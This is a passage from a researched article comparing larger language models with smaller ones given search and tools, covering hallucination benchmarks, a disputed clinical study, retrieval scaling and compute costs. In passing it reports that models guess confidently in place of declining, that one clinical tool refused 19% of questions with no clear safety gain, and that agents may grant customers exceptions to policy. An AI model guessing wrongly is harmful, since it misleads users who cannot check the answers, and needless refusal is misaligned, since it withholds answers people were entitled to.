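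A larger model lowers this share by raising *a*, as long as *h* doesn't rise too much. In the Gemini family, *h* rose with size, but accuracy rose so much that wrong answers still fell from 74% of all questions to 44%. In the GPT-5 family, wrong answers rose from 23% with Mini to 44% with the full model. Someone who can't check the answers would get three times as many correct ones from the full model, but also almost twice as many wrong ones. The two Claude models declined about two thirds of the questions, and the larger one had slightly lower rates of both kinds of error.

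Model size had no consistent effect on the hallucination rate. The rate was far higher for the full GPT-5 than for its two smaller versions, rose less steeply with size in the Gemini family, and was slightly lower for Claude Opus 4 than for Sonnet 4. Haas and colleagues did not use a prompt that rewards caution, which might explain some of the guessing. But Jackson and colleagues told every model that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting still had a hallucination rate of 81%. Among open models, larger ones did not consistently hallucinate less.

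Jackson and colleagues' main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong, for a score of roughly −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16% right but scored about −6 because it got just 22% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score in 2025, 4.8, although its accuracy was three percentage points lower than GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Haiku may suit tool-using systems, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can send the question to a search engine.

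A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model reliable. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate of any model, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can hardly know many of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question.

Current frontier models differ widely in hallucination rate. In the November 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%) and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly.

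In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is a light penalty for a wrong drug dose. With the ninefold penalty that Kalai and colleagues' rule gives for a 90% confidence threshold, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130, while a model that declined every question would score 0. The models might have answered more cautiously if the instructions had stated this penalty. Fable 5.1 could reduce its wrong answers to 5% of questions by learning enough facts to reach about 93% accuracy at the same hallucination rate, or by cutting its hallucination rate to 16% with its present knowledge.

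Hallucinations have decreased in some new model versions and increased in others. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, came first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the two models' release. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

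Calibration has improved more steadily with size than abstention has. In the SimpleQA study, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked models to state how confident they were. GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy better than GPT-4o mini's did, and o1-preview's better than o1-mini's, although all four were overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models also tended to be better calibrated as agents. But a well-calibrated model may still guess instead of abstaining, depending mostly on what its later training rewarded.

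### General models against clinical search tools

Many readers took a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, by a team at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, to settle the matter for medicine in favour of large general models. Its first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two products for clinicians. OpenEvidence answers medical questions with references to the literature and is free for verified US clinicians. UpToDate Expert AI is part of a long-established medical reference work and costs an individual about $699 a year.

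The published version used newer general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its three parts used a sample of 500 questions from MedQA, which resemble those in the US medical licensing exam, and another used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. All three general models outscored both clinical tools on both tests, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score.

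For the third part, the team took 100 questions clinicians had typed into the hospital's own GPT service during routine work. They added Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, as a free alternative. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could add a note about what was wrong. The last three columns of the table show how many problems the team identified from the notes on low-scoring answers.

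| System | Mean rating | Refused (%) | Factual errors | Safety-critical omissions | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. They agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although 89–95% of their ratings were within a point of each other. So the overall ranking is more dependable than the rating of any one answer.

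The clinicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained hallucinations, and no system had significantly more of either. With only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in such rare problems. There may be one, since the notes include 12 safety-critical omissions for OpenEvidence and two for Gemini. But notes were optional, and the team categorized them only afterwards, at a referee's request.

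A reference tool such as UpToDate may prevent an error by declining a question its sources don't cover, but the clinician still needs an answer. The general models refused far less often without a detectable increase in harm, so UpToDate's extra refusals had no clear safety benefit in this sample.

The general models could search the web in every run, and the clinical products they were compared with combine language models with retrieval from medical sources. The study therefore doesn't compare scale with lookup. Nobody outside the two companies that make the clinical products knows how large their models are or how their retrieval works. Google's AI Overviews also draw on search, and they scored about the same as the clinical products.

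The team suggest that "scale, alignment, and cross-domain reasoning" may matter more than specialisation for some tasks. They also concede that they can't tell why the clinical tools did worse. A smaller model, poor retrieval, a restrictive set of sources or an awkward layout could each explain the gap. To isolate the model's effect, the team would have needed to connect GPT-5.2 to OpenEvidence's sources or test it with search switched off.

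### The dispute over the study

According to the study's *Peer Review File*, the first version used MedQA and HealthBench but not the real clinical questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader for HealthBench. One referee objected that an OpenAI model had graded an OpenAI model on OpenAI's own test. Both question sets were also public, so the general models might have seen them in training. In response, the team added the hospital's private questions and the blinded clinicians, and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

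The new graders were the same three models that the study was testing. In the second round, the referee wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies", and asked the team to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary.

The referee also pointed out that the team had queried the general models through APIs but the clinical tools through their websites, where hidden instructions or length limits could have affected the answers. The team replied that the clinical tools had no public API. They declined to make all answers the same length, because layout and length are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That choice is reasonable for comparing products, but it makes the ratings less useful as a measure of medical knowledge.

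The two public tests also compared answers from different dates. The team queried the general models in February 2026 but took some of the clinical tools' answers from the previous autumn, so the general models may have had several months' more development. For the hospital's questions, they queried all the systems in February. They did not assess citation quality, which is a serious omission for this debate because being able to check the source is one of the main reasons to use a lookup tool.

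The other referee mentioned NOHARM, a clinical safety test on which a specialised medical model narrowly beat the best general one. The final paper cites it as a reason for caution. The team also dropped statistical comparisons between "clinical" and "general" systems as groups, because two products and three models are too few to represent either category.

The companies reacted angrily. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors demanding a retraction and a public apology. The company said the researchers had asked to use its system to power a competing product at their hospital, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, answered that the team had disclosed their interests as the journal and the hospital required, and stood by the results.

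OpenEvidence's cofounder, Daniel Nadler, also objected to public tests that the general models might have been trained on. The objection is fair for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't apply to the hospital's questions, which were never public. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the sample. The researchers published their marking scheme and some example questions, but not the full set. Withholding questions keeps them out of future training data but prevents other researchers from repeating the test, so one study can't fully satisfy both companies.

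Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that the ratings would favour general models because they write more fluently. The notes partly support this. OpenEvidence made about as many factual errors as GPT-5.2 and Claude, but received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers. It also left out safety information, which is harder to attribute to writing style.

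A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead of general models. None of its authors work for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers blind. This involvement is more direct than any that OpenEvidence's critics at NYU have disclosed with a rival product, though it doesn't prove the result wrong.

Both studies rate answers rather than patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at an education and research centre and was not involved in either study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases.

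### Rare facts

The best-known evidence that scale isn't enough comes from an older paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), in which Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents supported each of thousands of trivia answers. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten supporting documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

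Common facts might simply be easier, so the team also tested whether the supporting documents themselves made the difference. They deleted the documents for some questions, trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining data, and compared it with one trained on all the data. The first model did worse on the questions whose documents had been deleted.

Larger versions of BLOOM recalled more rare facts, but each fixed gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of parameters. Extending this trend for questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents in the training data gives an estimate that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as it had, to match a strong question-answering system of the time. When models were given relevant passages to read, their accuracy depended much less on how often a fact had appeared in training.

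Nobody has built a model anywhere near that size, yet Fable 5.1 answers two thirds of a set of questions chosen to be hard for experts. The questions are different, so this doesn't test the forecast directly, but it suggests that the straight line underestimated what developers could achieve. Developers have also used far more training text, changed how they train on it, and let models reason before answering, none of which varied in the BLOOM comparison.

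The finding about frequency has held up better than the forecast. In Li's test of obscure facts, open models of the same size did not improve significantly over time. A hospital's tramadol policy may not appear in any public document. It would then be at the lowest end of Kandpal and colleagues' frequency scale, and even a larger model trained on public text could not learn it.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

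Zhou and colleagues gave a second warning in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting data. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. In an avoidant response, the model declined to answer or wrote something beside the point.

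The larger models that had also learned to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, because they almost stopped avoiding questions. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided one. The models made errors on easier tasks as well as hard ones, so users could not find a level of difficulty at which answers were safe to leave unchecked. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones.

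The newest models in each family were larger and had also had much more training on instructions and human feedback, and the two effects are hard to separate. Some of the avoidance that disappeared in the newer models was incompetence. A model that replies to an addition problem with a paragraph of unrelated text has not recognised that it can't do the sum. A fair comparison would count only the cases where an older model declined for a sensible reason.

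Not all later models follow this pattern. GPT-5 does, declining about a tenth as often as GPT-5 Mini in the SimpleQA Verified results. But Claude Opus 4 declined nearly as often as the smaller Sonnet 4 and made fewer errors. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also shows that a developer can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. This doesn't happen automatically, so a buyer who moves to a larger model for its higher accuracy score has to check separately whether it guesses more.

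### Consistency from run to run

Short factual questions test only part of what an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents had become more reliable as their models became more capable. They ran agents repeatedly on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of web browsing, file reading and calculation. The models were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released over about 18 months.

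Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but the combined reliability scores improved only slightly. Agents often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. They usually coped with technical faults, such as a tool returning an error, but could still fail when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Calibration was among the biggest improvements in the newer models.

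The gap between capability and consistency is partly a result of how the team measures consistency. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half has an accuracy of 50% and a perfect consistency score of 1. If a better model still completes the first half every time and completes the others on half of its attempts, accuracy rises to 75%, but the average consistency score falls to 0.5 because the tasks it sometimes completes score zero. A model that is improving on harder tasks can therefore look less consistent for a while, even if it does no worse on any task.

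In this example, accuracy rises by 25 points, but pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight of eight attempts, rises only from 50% to 50.2%. An airline or hospital that needs the agent to work every time would therefore gain almost nothing. Further training might make the agent consistent on the tasks it now completes only half the time, and pass^8 would then rise quickly.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after the first version of the Princeton study, so its figures can't show whether that has begun to happen. The agents in the study also had tools throughout. Their inconsistency is a problem for advocates of both larger models and tool use, because neither a stronger model nor access to a search engine had removed it.

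## What happens when size and tools are varied separately?

In both the NYU study and the oncology study, several things changed at once. Separating the effect of size from the effect of tools requires testing at least two sizes of the same model, each with and without tools, on the same questions.

Suppose a small model scores 40% without tools and 70% with them, while a large model scores 60% and 75%. Tools add 30 points to the small model and 15 to the large one, while size adds 20 points without tools and only 5 with them. Someone who compared only the small model with tools to the large model without them would correctly report that the small model scored 10 points higher, but would miss that the large model with tools scored highest. Many published comparisons cover only two or three of these four combinations.

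### Small retrieval models against large ones

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites RETRO and Atlas, both from 2022, as early signs that a document store can hold some of the knowledge a model would otherwise keep in its weights. DeepMind's RETRO searched a database of two trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it was continuing. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DeepMind also trained models with and without retrieval at several sizes, and the benefit of retrieval stayed roughly constant from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters. These experiments varied size and retrieval separately, but they measured text prediction rather than the accuracy of answers.

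After training on only 64 examples, the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Atlas correctly answered about 42% of a set of real Google queries, three percentage points more than Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. PaLM had no search engine, so this again compares a small model with tools to a large model without them.

Mallen and colleagues then tested which questions retrieval helps with, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 simple questions about people, places and works. They used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects and improved little on obscure ones. Retrieval helped a lot with obscure subjects, but it sometimes replaced a correct answer about a popular subject with a wrong one. Searching only when the subject was obscure worked best and also saved computation. This is consistent with the formula for when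 lookup is worthwhile, since closed-book accuracy is already high for popular subjects.

### The 2023 evaluation that found little benefit

A year later, tools looked much less useful. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) ran 342 experiments with four models, including 62-billion- and 540-billion-parameter versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. The models had Google Search for two question sets that require combining several facts (StrategyQA and MuSiQue) and a calculator for two that require arithmetic (GSM8K and DROP). None were specially trained to use these tools, but each prompt contained three to seven worked examples (few-shot prompting).

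The team tried five ways of using tools. In one, the model splits a question into simpler ones and searches for each. In another, it writes a full answer first, then checks every claim with a search and corrects what doesn't match. Earlier papers had often compared a new tool method with a weak alternative, so to make the comparison fair, the team also had the models without tools reason step by step in several formats.

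On average, tools brought no clear improvement. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the best method used no tools. A method with tools was best for three of the four models on both MuSiQue and GSM8K, but for none on StrategyQA or DROP. With Flan-PaLM, a method without tools was best on two of the four sets at 62 billion parameters and on three at 540 billion. That fits the idea that larger models need tools less, but a difference of one question set is very weak evidence.

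Jacovi and colleagues also checked whether tools helped more with rare subjects, using page views as Mallen and colleagues had done, and found no such effect. This seems to contradict the PopQA results, likely because PopQA's questions are simple enough to use as search queries, while in Jacovi and colleagues' experiments the model usually had to work out what to search for. They then examined 50 errors. In the search tasks, about 60% came from a bad query, 10% from a bad search result and 30% from a wrong conclusion drawn from good results. In the calculator tasks, 80% came from bad inputs.

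Using tools also multiplied the models' input text by 5 to 10 and their output text by 2 to 5. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend that any comparison of tool methods report the amount of input and output text, hold the tools fixed, use several models and several sets of examples, and include more than one good method without tools.

Their result applies to models that have only seen a few examples of tool use. Jacovi (2024) later wrote in *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* that training models to use tools was more promising, and that GPT-4 and Gemini already had such training. The reinforcement learning experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this, since the trained models did far better than standard retrieval. If most failures come from bad queries, the obvious step is to train models to write better ones.

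### A grid with two sizes

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing every combination of model size and tool access with models trained to use tools. They tested Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The tools were web search, a program that runs Python code, and a file reader. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models could reason before acting.

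| Test | 8B, no tools | 8B, tools | 32B, no tools | 32B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (multi-step assistant tasks) | 8.5 | 21.8 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 6.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0 | 45.5 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

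On GAIA, tools added 13.3 points to the small model's score and 11.5 to the large one's. Quadrupling the model's size added 3.0 points without tools and 1.2 with them. Results on MuSiQue were similar, and on both tests the small model with tools clearly beat the large one without. Some GAIA tasks come with an attached file that a model can't open without a tool, so part of the gain from tools on GAIA comes from access to the question's own data, as with the scans in the oncology study.

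On GPQA, by contrast, size helped more than tools did. The larger model was 11 points better without tools and almost 15 points better with them, while tools made both models slightly worse. GPQA's questions are designed to be hard even for people with web access, so it makes sense that a search engine helped little. Size also helped more than tools on AIME.

Tools therefore help more than a fourfold increase in size when the model lacks a fact that is in a document, while increasing size helps more when the model lacks the necessary reasoning. A guideline question usually requires both, because the model must find the right rule and then apply it correctly to the patient.

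These are small samples. GAIA had 165 questions, so 23.0% and 21.8% differ by two correct answers, and AIME had only 60 problems. The scores are also very low by current standards, and a fourfold increase in size is modest when the largest open models have trillions of parameters.

Żywot and colleagues focused mainly on a different arrangement, in which one 8-billion-parameter model plans the work and hands searches, code and files to three helper models. A shared memory keeps a short record of each step. This system scored 23.0% on GAIA, the same as the single 32-billion-parameter model with tools, and 55.0% on AIME, ten points higher than that model. The AIME result seems at first to favor tools over size.

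The planner made no tool calls on AIME once it could reason first. The score rose to 60.0% when the researchers removed the program for running code, and fell to 36.7% when they removed the shared memory. The memory also holds the model's initial analysis, which may be why it mattered even without tools. Tools did matter on GAIA, where removing web search lowered the team's score from 23.0% to 13.3%.

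The size of the helpers made almost no difference when the planner could reason. With helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter planner scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% on GAIA. Without reasoning, it scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on the planner, which decides what to look up, than on the helpers, which carry out the search.

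### Evidence from stronger models

OpenScholar, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2024, answers scientific questions using a store of 45 million papers. On the team's test, its 8-billion-parameter model scored about 5% higher on correctness than GPT-4o without retrieval and invented far fewer citations. But when the team connected GPT-4o to the same store and search process, its correctness rose by 12%, which put the larger model ahead. The results with the clinical calculators followed the same pattern.

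Kang and colleagues found that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters could outscore one with 8 billion on MATH, a set of competition-style math problems. The small model wrote several solutions to each problem, used code to throw out those with calculation errors, and chose among the rest with a scoring model. The repeated attempts and the code both contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Eight attempts with the small model also take about as much computation as one attempt of the same length with the larger one.

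For recent large models, developers' own reports cover some combinations of size and tool use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a smaller model, Flash, with a larger one, Pro, at the highest reasoning setting. On SimpleQA Verified, the short factual questions from the previous section, Flash got 34.1% right and Pro 57.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, they scored 45.1% and 48.2%. The models were therefore about 24 points apart on stored facts but only 3 points apart on tool-assisted work. However, the two tests use different questions, and the second also tests reasoning, so these scores can't establish that tools closed the gap. Checking that would require giving both models the SimpleQA questions with search switched on. When Haas and colleagues did this with other models, the scores were almost perfect, which leaves little room for size to matter.

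*GameASG-Bench* (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to program 47 small computer games. It fully succeeded with 7 when it had no tools and with 18 when it had all of them, including a browser in which to try the game. Access to files, or to files and a syntax checker, left it at between 6 and 9. A limit on the number of steps could cancel the benefit. With every tool but only 30 steps, the model again completed 7 games, mostly because it ran out of steps before it had delivered anything. (The version without tools followed a different workflow, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

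Among current large models, parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model uses tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that span several applications. GLM 5.2 and its successor GLM 5.3 both have 744 billion parameters, but they scored 26.2 and 48.2. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 46.7, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54.8 with about a quarter as many parameters. These scores suggest that, above some size, training makes more difference than additional parameters. Because all four models are large, the scores don't suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model would do as well.

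### Dividing text between training and retrieval

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train a model on it or put it in a store for the model to search. Singh and colleagues measured this trade-off with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each model they built stores of different sizes from the same web collection, then fitted a formula to the results on nine question sets:

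$$\text{loss}=P-\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

The loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. *P* is the loss without retrieval, which falls as the model or its training data grows. The fraction is the benefit of retrieval, where *n* is the number of parameters in billions, *r* is the number of tokens in the store in billions, and *s* is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The Greek letters and *C* are constants that the team fitted for each question set.

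A positive δ means that retrieval lowers the loss more for small models. For SimpleQA, δ was 0.81, so tripling the parameters while keeping the same amount of training per parameter cuts the benefit by about 59%. Because of the logarithm, each added token helps less as the store grows. The best-fitting value of η was one million, the highest the team allowed. With that value, a store of 1 billion tokens gives 82% of the benefit of one with 20 billion. In the measurements, a store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain.

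For accuracy, by contrast, retrieval helped larger and more thoroughly trained models more on the six multiple-choice sets where the team could fit a formula to error rates. A retrieved passage can raise the probability of both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and only a model that separates the two gets more questions right. This is evidence that size and lookup complement each other when the goal is correct answers, but it comes from school science and common-sense questions. The small models got so few of the purely factual questions exactly right that the team couldn't fit accuracy on those.

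Most of the benefit didn't depend on new information. For the three largest models, a store of text the model had already trained on gave 72–92% of the benefit of a store of unseen text. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's argument that a database can help even if it holds only the training text.

Retrieval was a poor substitute for training until a model had been trained on about five tokens per parameter. Beyond that point, adding a token to the store helped more than training on another one. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, about 80 for each of its main parameters, so current models are far past the threshold if it holds at their size. Nobody has tested that, and retrieval already reduced loss only slightly at 3 billion parameters. The experiment also used one fixed search method and a random sample of web text. A hospital's store of 10 million tokens could help much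 more per token, since it contains exactly the rules its doctors ask about.

### What a lookup costs

For each token it reads or writes, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use. That is about 2*N* operations per token for *N* such parameters, ignoring attention, the part of the computation that relates tokens to each other. A small model that looks something up reads more text than a large model that answers from memory, but does less computation per token.

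For example, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 10,000 tokens of guidelines and writes 500 needs 2 × 8 billion × 10,500, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. A 400-billion-parameter model that reads a 500-token question and writes 500 tokens from memory needs 2 × 400 billion × 1,000, or 8 × 10¹⁴. The large model uses almost five times as much compute, and the small model could process about 50,000 tokens before it used the same amount.

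That calculation assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that also varies the number, using 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The table compares these models using the same formula.

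| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B, with lookup | 10,000 | 500 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Dense 400B, from memory | 500 | 500 | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kimi K3, from memory | 500 | 500 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from memory | 500 | 500 | 0.24 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with lookup | 10,000 | 500 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The small model has largely lost its advantage in computation. DeepSeek's model can process the same guidelines with about as much computation as the dense 8-billion-parameter model, and can answer without them using a seventh of that. The small model still needs far less memory. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card, while DeepSeek's 748 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes. That difference could determine which model a hospital chooses if it wants to run its own for a few hundred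 questions a day.

Agents can need more computation than a single reading of the text would, because they may process the whole conversation again after every tool call. Suppose an agent starts with a 500-token question and makes ten calls that each return 2,000 tokens. If it reprocesses everything on each of its eleven turns, it processes 115,500 tokens in total. This takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than twice as many as the dense 400-billion-parameter model needs to answer from memory. If the software saves intermediate results between turns, the agent processes only 20,500 tokens, but the saved results take up memory. Much of the design of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is meant to make them smaller.

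Tools also add delay. On two H100 graphics cards, Żywot and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took an average of 3.0 seconds per question without tools and 24.8 seconds with them. The 32-billion-parameter model took 4.7 and 34.3 seconds. Giving the small model tools therefore added more than 20 seconds per question, while quadrupling its size added less than 2. The team of small models, which kept short notes instead of the full conversation, took 8.5 seconds.

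Somebody also has to build the store and keep it current. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to index a 10,000-token guideline, roughly as many as a small model needs to answer one question from it. Indexing all 700 drug labels from the FDARxBench test would take about as much computation as answering 500 questions. The store also takes up little space. One with 20 billion tokens needed about 4 gigabytes for its compressed index and up to 80 for the text. Most of the effort is human work, such as noticing that a guideline has changed, removing the old version, and deciding which rule applies when the hospital's policy and the national guideline disagree. A model that answers from memory needs no such upkeep, but it keeps giving the old hepatitis threshold until its developer retrains it.

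### Models with lookup built in

Some developers now build a form of lookup into the model itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University. An ordinary model uses several of its early layers just to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. At each point in the text, Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a very large table. The model adds the numbers stored in those rows, which are learned in training, to its own computation, and gives them less weight if they don't fit the context.

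Two models each had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active per token, and both were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One was a normal mixture of experts. The other had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table instead of the experts. The table raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, from 57.4% to 60.4%, and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Because size and computation were equal, the difference must come from how the model used its parameters.

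In smaller experiments, the best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive at any moment. A larger share left the model too little capacity for reasoning. The team also switched the table off in a finished model. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell to 29% of the original, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of theirs. The table therefore held much of the model's factual knowledge, although some of the loss may have come from running the model without the table when it had always been trained with it.

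Looking up rows in a table like this adds little delay. The text determines which rows are needed, so the software can fetch them from ordinary memory in advance. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed a model by less than 3%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes 196 billion parameters of this kind, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar table, according to *NGM* (2026).

Engram is best understood as a more efficient way of scaling parameters. Unlike the entries in a guideline store, its rows are learned numbers, so nobody can read them, cite them or replace an outdated one by hand. Engram also did little for obscure facts. It raised the PopQA score from 19.2% to 19.4%, and a version with a table three times as large reached 21.2%.

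Limited-memory language models store facts outside their weights, in a form that people can read. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced the idea with a database of simple statements about named subjects. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced those statements with short pieces of ordinary text, each linked to its source document. Before training, software marks every fact in the training text, such as a date or a birthplace. The model then learns to predict the text around each fact, but not the fact itself, and to write a marker where a fact belongs. Software uses the model's internal state at that point as a search vector and inserts the closest entry from a store of about 240 million Wikipedia facts.

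The team trained models of two sizes, each with and without the store. They also tested the models trained with the store after switching off their access to it. The table gives the scores in percent. The last row shows a larger, ordinary model trained on far more text.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M, ordinary | 6.4 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| 135M, with fact store | 28.4 | 47.3 | 18.2 |
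| 135M, store switched off | 4.7 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| 360M, ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| 360M, with fact store | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
| 360M, store switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, ordinary | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 |

The store added 18 to 32 points at either size, while going from 135 to 360 million parameters added at most 3. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on TriviaQA, where many answers are well known, but the 135-million-parameter model with the store scored almost twice as high on the obscure subjects of PopQA, as one would expect from the work of Mallen and colleagues. The models also scored about as well on general language tests as ordinary models of the same size, so leaving out the facts did no obvious harm.

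Feldman and colleagues report that a version trained on more web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their model was tested open-book and the other two closed-book. Anthropic's models may also score low partly because they decline to answer so many of these questions.

An operator can make such a model forget a fact by deleting its entry, and the team showed that this works without damaging the rest of the model. But the model depends on its store. With the store switched off, it completed factual statements far less accurately than an ordinary model of the same size. For the smaller version, accuracy was 21.7%, against 38.2% for the ordinary model. These models are also thousands of times smaller than current frontier models and draw mostly on encyclopedia facts, so it is unclear how they would handle a dosing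 rule with three exceptions.

Most of the remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and fewer from not searching. The models rarely misused a fact they had retrieved. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so even models trained from the start to look up facts sometimes didn't when they should have.

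## Do agents follow the written rules they are given?

Clinical guidelines mostly contain advice about patients, but a company's policy also contains rules about what the agent itself may do, such as which tickets it may refund and when it has to ask the customer first. The operator can often place the whole policy in the model's context. Applying the rules is harder, because one rule may depend on a condition elsewhere in the document, have exceptions, or matter only if another rule doesn't apply. Customers also press for exceptions, and models trained to be helpful may grant them.

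### A customer, a policy and a database

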